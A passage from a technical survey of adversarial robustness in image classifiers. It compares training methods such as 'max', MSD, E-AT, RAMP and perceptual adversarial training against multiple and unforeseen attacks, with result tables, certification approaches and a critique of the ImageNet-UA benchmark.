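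The three networks with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score, and they had the lowest clean accuracies of all 16. The worst-case score is the minimum over 180 cells, so a single badly handled attack determines it. Elastic warping and small pixel shifts were generally the hardest attacks to resist. The best network on elastic attacks, which was trained on ℓ∞ noise, reached only 38.48% of the specialists' accuracy on average over the 20 strengths.

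Dai and colleagues also trained networks on the perceptual distance to see which practices from single-attack research carry over. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score because of elastic attacks. More data improved the average but not the worst case. The two smaller architectures generally scored higher than the two larger ones, although larger networks usually do better against the attack used in training.

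These standings date from 2023. The MultiRobustBench website ranks networks on the same nine attack types and 20 strengths, with separate leaderboards for the average and the worst case. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, lists worst-case robustness to many attacks as an open problem, but it relies on the 2023 result and adds no newer measurement.

### Transfer across budgets of one norm

The training and test attacks can also differ only in size. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at each of five ℓ∞ budgets and tested each model at all five with 20-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

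| Trained at | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

In nearly every column, the network trained at the tested budget does best. Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others. This is a fairer description of networks trained at a small budget and tested at a larger one than of the reverse. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a network that withstands 8/255 on a picture also withstands 1/255 on it. A network trained at 8/255 and attacked at 1/255 scores 6.5 points lower than one trained at 1/255, but the gap is 22.6 points when the two budgets are swapped.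 On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, a wider network trained at 1/255 kept 3.47% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for one trained at 8/255.

A developer unsure of the attacker's budget should therefore lean toward a large training budget, if the loss of clean accuracy is tolerable. Drawing the training budget at random, as Kang and colleagues did, is a compromise. Hou and Liu's version gained 3.5 points of clean accuracy over training at 8/255 but lost 3.9 points of accuracy against attacks at that budget.

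The ranking of the networks also changes with the test budget. The network trained at 1/255 beats the one trained at 8/255 when tested at 2/255 but loses by almost 15 points at 4/255. Averaged over the five columns, the network trained at 4/255 comes first with 70.62%, although it is well behind at 8/255. An evaluator who reports only one budget is in effect choosing which network ranks first. Scionis and colleagues found the same problem among published defences, where all ten ImageNet networks they ranked under ℓ∞ moved at least two places when the budget changed.

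The Defense Optimality Index ranks networks by the whole curve of accuracy against budget. The highest accuracy that any network in the pool reaches at each budget forms a frontier, and the index measures how far a network's curve falls below that frontier over the whole range. This avoids basing the ranking on a single budget, but the frontier depends on which networks are in the pool. A developer who cares only about small changes to an image may also reasonably prefer a network that ranks low.

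Hou and Liu propose a network that takes the budget as a second input and adjusts its internal activations accordingly. Given the correct budget, it averaged 74.66% over the five columns, better than any of the specialists, with 4.6% more parameters than one of them. But the defender does not know the attacker's budget. When the network was set to expect unaltered pictures and then attacked at 8/255, its accuracy was 11.68%. When it was always set to 8/255, it averaged 73.14% and scored 45.16% at that budget, so most of the gain remains even when the attacker's budget is unknown. However, this setting lowers clean accuracy from 93.85% to 87.44%.

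## Training against several known attacks at once

A network trained against one attack often fails against another, so the obvious remedy is to train it against all the known attacks. Combining networks that were each trained against a different attack is less promising because, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, an ensemble of two networks, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither.

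### The "max" and "avg" objectives

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to extend adversarial training to perturbation sets $S_1,\dots,S_n$. Both attack each training picture once with each type of attack. The "avg" strategy trains on all the altered copies, and the "max" strategy trains only on the copy with the highest loss:

$$\text{avg: }\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],\qquad \text{max: }\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i}\,\max_{\delta\in S_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

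The first aims at average accuracy over the attacks, and the second at union accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of up to 2000/255, "max" reached 61.1% union accuracy and "avg" reached 59.4%. The network trained on ℓ1 alone, the better of the two specialists, reached 53.1%. If a single network matched each specialist on its own norm and failed on the same pictures under both attacks, its union accuracy would be 66.2%, about five points higher than that of "max".

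Both jointly trained networks classified every training picture correctly under attack, so the shortfall appeared only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised the training pictures because they could not find features that resist both attacks.

Training can also miss an easy solution. The rotation attack on CIFAR-10 leaves black pixels where the image no longer fills the frame. A program could send images with black pixels to the rotation specialist and the rest to the ℓ∞ specialist. That would give the best possible average accuracy, about 77%, but the "avg" network reached only 73.0%. The program might still do badly on union accuracy.

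In training on MNIST against attacks in three norms, gradient masking made the results much worse. Computation is a more general problem, because each additional type of attack requires another full attack on every training image.

### Multi steepest descent

"Max" runs a separate PGD attack for each norm, and each run ignores the room that the other norms allow. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the runs into a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step works as follows:

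1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered picture.
2. For each norm, take the step that suits it and project the result onto that norm's ball. The ℓ∞ step uses the signs of the gradient, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient itself, and the ℓ1 step changes the few values with the largest gradients.
3. Run the network on the three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.

In symbols, with $v_p$ for the step and $\Pi_p$ for the projection,

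$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big),\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}L\big(\theta,x+\delta_p^{(t+1)},y\big).$$

The attack can move between balls along the way, but the final image always lies in one of them. The three candidates share one gradient, so training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, while "max" takes almost three times as much.

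Maini and colleagues reported that MSD reached 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 over ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, with 81.1% clean accuracy. "Avg" reached 40.6% union accuracy and "max" 34.9%. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4%, "max" 42.1% and "avg" 34.9%, so the two older strategies ranked in the opposite order. Both were also hard to tune on MNIST. Only 10% of the settings tried for "max" gave more than 40% robust accuracy, while about 40% of the MSD settings gave more than 50%.

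MSD's CIFAR-10 advantage over "max" disappeared when Croce and Hein retrained the same kind of network, an 18-layer ResNet, using a stronger training attack for every method. "Max" reached 44.0% and MSD 43.9%. Most of the earlier gap therefore probably came from weak attacks or poor tuning of "max". MSD still takes less computation.

### Quick fine-tuning on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein cut the cost further by leaving ℓ2 out of training, since at the customary budgets robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ brings ℓ2 robustness with it, exactly for linear classifiers and roughly for neural networks. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), attacks each batch of pictures with only one of the two norms. It picks the norm at random, with probability

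$$\frac{\mathrm{err}_p}{\mathrm{err}_1+\mathrm{err}_\infty},\qquad p\in\{1,\infty\},$$

where $\mathrm{err}_p$ is the network's recent training error under that attack. If the network is failing 60% of the time under ℓ1 and 40% under ℓ∞, it gets ℓ1 batches 60% of the time.

A developer can also apply the method to a network that someone else has already made robust to one norm. Three epochs (passes through the training images) took eight minutes in total and raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 from 7.7% to 42.2%. Its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 48.1% to 44.3% and its clean accuracy from 83.7% to 82.7%. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised a small vision transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, while its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. Fine-tuning a network with no initial robustness did not work well.

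The table compares the methods on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. The times come from fine-tuning the same architecture.

| Training | Clean | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 6.3% | 151 |
| One of three norms at random per batch | 83.9% | 40.4% | 161 |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 40.1% | 479 |
| "Max" | 80.4% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% | 306 |
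| E-AT | 81.9% | 42.4% | 160 |

The ℓ∞ specialist had 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, the lowest score of the three specialists on their own norms. "Max" is therefore about four points below what the separate networks' scores suggest is attainable, similar to the five-point gap in the first experiment. E-AT scores less than two points lower than "Max" and takes a third of the time.

Large networks lose more accuracy relative to networks trained against a single norm. Croce and Hein fine-tuned one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of the time, a very wide ResNet trained with additional data, for three epochs. Union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, but ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Networks of the same architecture trained against a single norm had at least 65.6% accuracy on that norm, about 14 points above the fine-tuned network's union accuracy. Longer fine-tuning improved union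 accuracy, so part of this gap is due to the short training.

### RAMP

In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tried to preserve a network's robustness to attacks in one norm while fine-tuning it on another. They had seen a single epoch of ℓ1 training remove much of the ℓ∞ robustness of a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

RAMP first picks the two norms whose balls have the largest volume, which are ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at the customary CIFAR-10 budgets. It attacks each picture under both and trains on the worse result, as "max" does. It then adds a penalty on the pictures that the network still classifies correctly under the first attack. If $p_q$ and $p_r$ are the network's output probabilities on the two altered copies of such a picture, the loss is

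$$L_{\max}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_q^{(i)}\,\|\,p_r^{(i)}\big),$$

where $n_c$ counts those pictures and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty pushes the network to give the second copy the answer it already gets right on the first.

When training from scratch, RAMP also tries to recover clean accuracy. In each epoch it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on adversarial ones, then compares how the two copies' parameters changed in each layer. In layers where the changes point in broadly the same direction, it blends part of the clean change with the adversarial one. In the other layers it discards the clean change.

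On the ResNet-18, RAMP reached 44.6% union accuracy with 81.2% clean accuracy. Its 0.6-point lead over "max" is no larger than the variation between training runs. The gains were clearer for large networks. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the same very wide ResNet with both methods and tested on the full CIFAR-10 test set. RAMP reached 53.3% union accuracy with 90.6% clean accuracy, compared with 51.6% and 89.6% for E-AT. On ImageNet with the small transformer, RAMP reached 29.1% union accuracy with 66.0% clean accuracy, compared with 23.4% and 68.4% for E-AT. RAMP takes more computation per epoch than E-AT and less than "max".

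The 23.4% for E-AT is lower than the 26.7% that Croce and Hein had measured for the same architecture, so the same method's union accuracy can differ by several points between papers.

E-AT's shortcut works poorly when the ℓ2 budget is far larger than ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training can cover. When Jiang and Singh raised that budget from 0.5 to 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, against 35.6% for "max" and 37.1% for RAMP. Before dropping a norm from training, a developer should check that training on the others covers it at the chosen budgets.

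The union accuracies are also close to the accuracy against the hardest single attack. The ResNet-18 trained with RAMP had its lowest single-attack accuracy under ℓ∞, at 46.0%, only 1.4 points above its union accuracy. A model that classifies an image correctly under the hardest attack therefore usually does so under the others too, and nearly all the remaining room for improvement is in robustness to that attack.

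### Results from 2025 and 2026

Three papers from 2026 tested smaller networks or harder datasets, so their results cannot be compared directly with RAMP's 53.3%. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) routes each image to specialised parts of a network. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on 100 ImageNet classes, against 35.84% for MSD. Its clean accuracy on those ImageNet classes was 73.58%. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on the network's weights to RAMP and reports the best union accuracy yet at two unusual sets of budgets.

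In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the objective fixed and changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. They trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and tested on those two and ℓ2. On a wide ResNet, the standard optimiser gave 37.74% union accuracy and 78.19% clean accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes two gradients per update, gave 40.64% and 78.75%. The 2.9-point gain in union accuracy is larger than the gap between E-AT and "max" in the table above, so a comparison of training objectives means little unless the optimiser is the same.

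When training stops matters even more. A larger wide ResNet, trained for about 52 hours with the newer optimiser Muon, had 39.15% union accuracy at its best checkpoint but 11.10% at the end, because its ℓ1 accuracy collapsed. Over the same period its clean accuracy rose from 76.41% to 86.51%, so choosing a checkpoint by clean accuracy alone would have kept the less robust network. On ImageNet, union accuracy with the standard optimiser fell from 20.17% at the best checkpoint, where clean accuracy was 56.02%, to 7.76% at the end.

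Vision transformers gained little from joint training in the same study. Trained with the standard optimiser, a medium-sized one had 28.10% union accuracy after ℓ∞ training alone and 29.62% after joint training, compared with 7.95% and 37.74% for the wide ResNet. The transformer was the weaker network overall, but ℓ∞ training gave it much more protection against ℓ1 than it gave the ResNet.

Joint training works less well when the attacks differ more. Xie and colleagues compared defences against ℓ∞ noise and colour shifts on CIFAR-100. RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy against the noise, as much as a network trained on noise alone, but only 2.9% against the colour attack. Their own method, TaFD, uses a small classifier to predict the type of attack from the image's spatial frequencies, then applies filters trained for that type. It kept 13.6% against the noise and 37.4% against the colour attack. TaFD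 is more balanced, but its accuracy against the noise is nearly half lower than RAMP's, and its union accuracy can be at most 13.6%.

The meaning of "union" also varies between papers. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. By that definition, the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 of Croce and Hein, with 48.1% under ℓ∞ and 59.7% under ℓ2, would score 53.9%, but its accuracy against an adversary that can choose either norm cannot exceed 48.1%.

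### Attacks that mix two perturbations

The union adversary chooses one kind of change for each picture. A more flexible adversary could combine two kinds, such as rotating a picture slightly and then adding a little noise. Tramèr and Boneh modelled this by letting the adversary split its budget. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, it may use a fraction $\beta$ of the full budget for the first kind of change and a fraction $1-\beta$ of the full budget for the second.

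Against a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two kinds of ℓp noise is no more effective than using the stronger kind alone. For the classifier with evenly spread weights on CIFAR-10, the full ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by 1.74 and the full ℓ1 attack by 0.22, so half of each lowers it by 0.98. A split always gives a weighted average of the two effects, which cannot exceed the larger one. Geometrically, the mixtures fill the convex hull of the two balls, and a linear classifier that is robust on both balls is also robust on the hull. An adversary allowed the full budget of both kinds at once would add the two effects and lower the margin further.

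Neural networks are only roughly linear near an image, and mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 "max" network from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh consider this consistent with the linear prediction, although that prediction is no drop in accuracy.

Rotations and shifts behave differently because their effect is not proportional to their budget. In the model with one strong feature and many weak ones, the adversary swaps the strong feature with the most misleading weak feature in reach. With 49 weak features in reach, the most misleading lies on average about 2.24 standard deviations from the mean, and with 24 it lies about 1.95 away. Half the budget therefore does roughly nine tenths of the damage, leaving the other half for noise. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in this model, dividing the budget between the two attacks is strictly stronger than choosing one of them,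 against any linear classifier that gives every feature positive weight and the strong one the most.

Their experiments supported this. They tried random rotations and shifts at reduced strength, ran an ℓ∞ attack with the remaining budget on each, and kept the worst result. Networks trained on both kinds of change, but not on their combination, fell from 65.7% to 56.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Because the rotations and shifts were random, a better search might lower these figures further. A developer could train on the combination too, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of attacks.

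### Certificates for several norms

Attacks give only upper bounds on accuracy, whereas a certificate proves that no change within a stated budget alters the network's answer on a given picture. A proof for one norm also covers the largest ball of any other norm that fits inside the certified one. For CIFAR-10 pictures the implied budgets are:

| Certified budget | Implied ℓ∞ | Implied ℓ2 | Implied ℓ1 |
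|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

An ℓ∞ certificate at the customary budget thus covers about a sixteenth of the customary ℓ2 budget and almost none of the ℓ1 budget.

Two certificates together can imply more than either alone, if the network is linear over a large enough region. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, used the fact that networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, divide the space of pictures into regions and are exactly linear within each. Where the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls around a picture both fit inside one region, the proof extends to their convex hull. The hull contains the ℓp ball of radius

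$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\big(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q\big)^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. For ℓ2 and the customary budgets this is the radius of about 0.6 that E-AT relies on. Without linearity the guarantee is hardly better than that of the ℓ1 certificate alone. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels, so its advantage over the weaker bound grows with picture size, up to a factor of 5.3 for CIFAR-10.

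The hull also contains every mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise that splits the budget between the two, so these proofs cover the mixed ℓp adversary. To make the proofs possible, Croce and Hein added a training penalty that pushes the nearest region boundaries and decision boundaries away from each training image in both norms. They later acknowledged that the approach works only for small networks and relatively small budgets.

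A second approach, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range the adversary can reach and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. It doesn't need the network to be linear around the picture. For example, if a unit computes $2a-b$, where $a$ lies between 0.37 and 0.43 and $b$ between 0.57 and 0.63, its output lies between 0.11 and 0.29. The method certifies the picture if the lowest possible final score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. It fails to certify many safe pictures because it treats units as if they could all reach their extremes at once, which makes the ranges too wide in deeper layers.

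*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) builds a method called CURE on this idea. CURE finds an adversarial example inside a slightly reduced ball and propagates a small box around it, which gives tighter ranges than a box around the whole ball. It does this for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, then combines the two losses by a weighted sum, by taking the larger, or by giving each norm half of the batch. These options closely resemble "avg", "max" and random sampling, respectively. CURE also adds a penalty, similar to RAMP's, that aligns the bounds for the two norms on pictures already certified for one of them.

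Certified networks are as specialised as adversarially trained ones. On CIFAR-10 with the usual budgets, a network trained for ℓ∞ certificates had 6.0% certified accuracy under ℓ2, and one trained for ℓ2 had 0% under ℓ∞. CURE's abstract reports that the method improves certified union accuracy "to" 32.0% on MNIST, 25.8% on CIFAR-10 and 10.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, across several budgets. The introduction has "up to" instead, so these figures may be gains over an earlier method rather than accuracy levels. If they are levels, they are far below the accuracies that jointly trained networks keep under attack, even though CURE trains for two norms and those networks face three.

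Jiang and colleagues found that training for both norms also increased the share of pictures they could certify against other changes. On CIFAR-10 they report 6.8% for geometric transformations such as rotation, with the same ambiguity of wording, and 16.0% for patches. Each type of change needed its own proof, because a recoloured, rotated or partly covered picture usually lies far outside every ℓp ball. A mixture of rotation and noise would need another proof. Each proof also covers only one picture, so certified accuracy on a test set only estimates how often the network will be certifiably safe on new pictures.

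## Testing on attacks the defender has not seen

Joint training and certificates cover only the attacks on a developer's list, and a deployed classifier may encounter others. To estimate how well it will perform against those, evaluators hold back some attacks, much as they hold back test images. The developer may train on any other attack, but may not use the held-out ones for training or for choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty.

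Researchers differ on what makes an attack unseen. Kaufmann and colleagues count an attack as unseen if the developer did not use it. By that rule, an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 is unseen for a network trained at 8/255, although every change the attack can make lies inside the perturbation set used in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, are stricter. They call the training perturbation set the source and the adversary's set the target, and they count the adversary as unforeseen only if the target contains the whole source and more.

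### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for unseen attacks on ImageNet classifiers, from a collection of nineteen attacks outside the ℓp family, eighteen of them new. In each one, PGD adjusts the numbers $\delta$ in the formula $A(x,\delta)$ given earlier, which Kaufmann and colleagues call latent variables. Eight core attacks make up the score. They include elastic warping, JPEG noise and Glitch, which earlier sections described, and five more:

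- **Wood** draws concentric rings over the picture, and PGD adjusts the inputs to the waves that form them.
- **Gabor** partly covers the picture with patterned noise, and PGD adjusts the scattered points from which the pattern grows.
- **Kaleidoscope** lays coloured polygons over the picture and adjusts their colours and the brightness of their edges.
- **Pixel** divides the picture into blocks and adjusts how far each block fades into its average colour.
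- **Snow** adjusts the intensity of individual snowflakes.

Developers may tune their defences on the other eleven attacks, which include fog, blur and whirlpools. The attacker has full access to the network, and a defence may not block gradients. The score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is the mean accuracy over the set $\mathbf{A}$ of eight core attacks, each at its own fixed budget $\varepsilon_A$:

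$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{acc}(A,\varepsilon_A).$$

There are three sets of budgets, and the usual score uses the middle one. On ImageNet, each core attack runs for 80 to 100 steps.

Optimising the distortions can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the distortions without optimising them, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy and one trained on ℓ2 attacks averaged 43.2%. After optimisation, the ordinary network fell to 1.6% and the ℓ2-trained one to 13.9%. A test with random snow and polygons would therefore have given the wrong ranking for performance under attack.

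### Scores of adversarially trained and pretrained networks

The table gives accuracies in per cent for six ImageNet networks. The ℓ∞ row shows accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at 4/255.

| Test | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ResNet-50, ℓ2 at 5 | ConvNeXt-V2-large | ViT-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 87.3 | 76.8 | 86.1 |
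| ℓ∞ | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 15.3 |
| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 19.2 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 26.3 | 42.6 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 47.2 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 | 21.4 | 13.8 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 8.1 | 46.2 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
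| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 19.5 | 29.9 |

Two of the three best networks had no adversarial training. DINOv2 is a vision transformer pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images, and ConvNeXt-V2 is a convolutional network whose pretraining included filling in hidden parts of images. ConvNeXt-V2 has no ℓ∞ robustness, yet its UA2 is nearly twice that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. But it is also much larger and more modern, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

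DINOv2's ℓ∞ accuracy needs correcting. One table in the paper lists 27.7% for ℓ∞ and 27.2% for UA2, but the eight separate results average 27.7%, so 27.7% is the UA2. Two other tables give 15.3% for ℓ∞. Even that is far too high, because two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack cut accuracy to 0.0% at the same budget. The PGD results already showed a sign of this, since accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the budget increased fourfold, from 2/255 to 8/255.

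The eight core attacks use the same kind of PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 may be inflated too. The ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8% under the stronger attacks. DINOv2's top ranking is therefore uncertain until somebody runs the core attacks with a better optimiser.

### What a mean over eight attacks hides

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training because the ℓ2-trained network averaged 13.9% and the ℓ∞-trained one 10.0%. That whole advantage comes from JPEG noise, on which the ℓ2-trained network scored 39.7% and the ℓ∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they averaged 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. The comparison also depends on the training budgets. The networks trained with the smallest budgets, 1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, both had 69.1% clean accuracy and scored 6.4%. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with 50 million generated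 images scored 51.2% after ℓ2 training and 51.5% after ℓ∞ training.

ConvNeXt-V2's 19.2% average includes 0% accuracy under JPEG noise, so an adversary free to choose among the eight attacks would fool it on every picture. The gap between average and union accuracy can be even wider with more attacks. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025), an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 44.25% over twelve attacks, including the core eight, but its union accuracy was 0.10%.

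The attacks are also public, so anyone can train on Snow or Kaleidoscope, as some researchers have done for other purposes. A network trained this way can get a high UA2, but that score is poor evidence of how well it would resist new attacks.

### Perceptual adversarial training

One way to prepare for unknown attacks is to train on a perturbation set broad enough to contain most of them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) defines such a set with LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance that normalises the activations in each layer before comparing them, written $d(x,x')$ below. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains the classifier on the worst-case image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each training image.

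Projecting onto this set is hard, so their main attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'}\;\Big(\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x')-z_y(x')\Big)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big).$$

The first part rises as the score of a wrong class overtakes that of the right one. The second is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. The full attack adjusts $\lambda$ until the result stays within the limit. Training uses a faster version that skips this search and sometimes exceeds the limit.

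Laidlaw and colleagues compared the distance with human perception by showing people pairs of pictures, each for one second, and asking whether they were the same. Across the attacks they tried, the distance computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. They then tested networks on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise, small shifts of pixels, and recolouring.

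| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Pixel shifts | Recolouring | Union of the four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All four, "max" | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, distance from the classifier itself | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

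Both PAT networks had higher union accuracy than the network from "max" training, although "max" training used all four attacks and took four times as long. On 100 ImageNet classes, PAT reached 32.5% union accuracy over five attacks, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training.

These attacks were unseen only in the looser sense. LPIPS gives similar distances to very different changes that people find about equally visible, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose it because the resulting set nearly contains the narrower ones. Dai and colleagues made the same objection in 2022, which is part of why they required the target to be larger than the source. The last column shows a more troubling result. The AlexNet version trained with a distance limit of 1, but LPA cut its accuracy to 9.8% with a limit of 0.5. PAT therefore left the network weak even against changes within its training limit, perhaps because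 the quick training attack missed many adversarial examples there.

PAT's advantage is small on attacks outside that set. Kaufmann and colleagues tested PAT on a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, which includes polygon and snow attacks, and it scored 26.2%. They report the best ℓp-trained model's score as 22.6% in the main text and 25.0% in the full results, so PAT's gain is between 1.2 and 3.6 points.

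### Variation regularisation

PAT enlarges the training set. Variation regularisation keeps the set and limits how far the network's output can move within it. In their 2022 paper, Dai and colleagues split a classifier into a feature extractor $h$ and a top layer, and defined the variation of $h$ over a perturbation set $N$ as

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big],$$

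the average distance between the two altered copies of a picture whose features lie furthest apart. If the loss changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of change in the scores, and the scores by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in the features, then the adversarial risks on the target $T$ and source $S$ satisfy

$$R(T)-R(S)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

The source set includes the unaltered picture, so the highest loss in that set is at least the clean loss. The gap for that picture is therefore at most the highest loss in the target set minus the clean loss. The target picture with the highest loss and the unaltered picture both lie in the target set, so their features differ by no more than the maximum in $V(h,T)$.

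The developer cannot compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$, so the argument needs an expansion function, an increasing function $s$ with $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$. For example, by the dual-norm rule, the variation of a single linear feature $w\cdot x$ over an ℓp ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is $2\varepsilon\|w\|_q$. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, adding the ℓ2 ball to an ℓ∞ source multiplies the variation by at most 15.9, and adding the ℓ∞ ball to an ℓ2 source multiplies it by at most 3.5. A bound on the source variation therefore gives a bound on the target variation, though the bound for the ℓ∞ source is very loose.

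If the source set contains only the unaltered picture, its variation is always zero and gives no information about any other set. Nobody has proved that a useful $s$ exists for neural networks. Dai and colleagues measured 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each of two sources and found that a straight line with a small slope worked as $s$ for all of them.

The method adds the variation over the source set to the adversarial training loss, with a weight $\lambda$. For a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ changes, this raised accuracy on the union of larger ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, pixel shifts and recolouring from 2.48% to 12.59%. Accuracy on the source attack rose from 47.47% to 48.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.83% to 72.91%. The tradeoff was better with training on ℓ2 changes, where union accuracy rose from 0.33% to 11.77% and clean accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

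The largest gain was against pixel shifts, from 0.76% to 34.40% after ℓ2 training. AutoAttack produced the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 figures, but it doesn't cover pixel shifts, so the pixel-shift gain is less certain. The weight $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 1 across the networks, and readers of any such result should check that nobody chose its value by looking at the target attacks.

The penalty, combined with PAT at a distance limit of 0.5, raised accuracy under LPA from 2.2% to 29.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, the combination scored 29.5%, compared with 26.2% for PAT alone, but clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.4%.

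### Augmentation and pretraining

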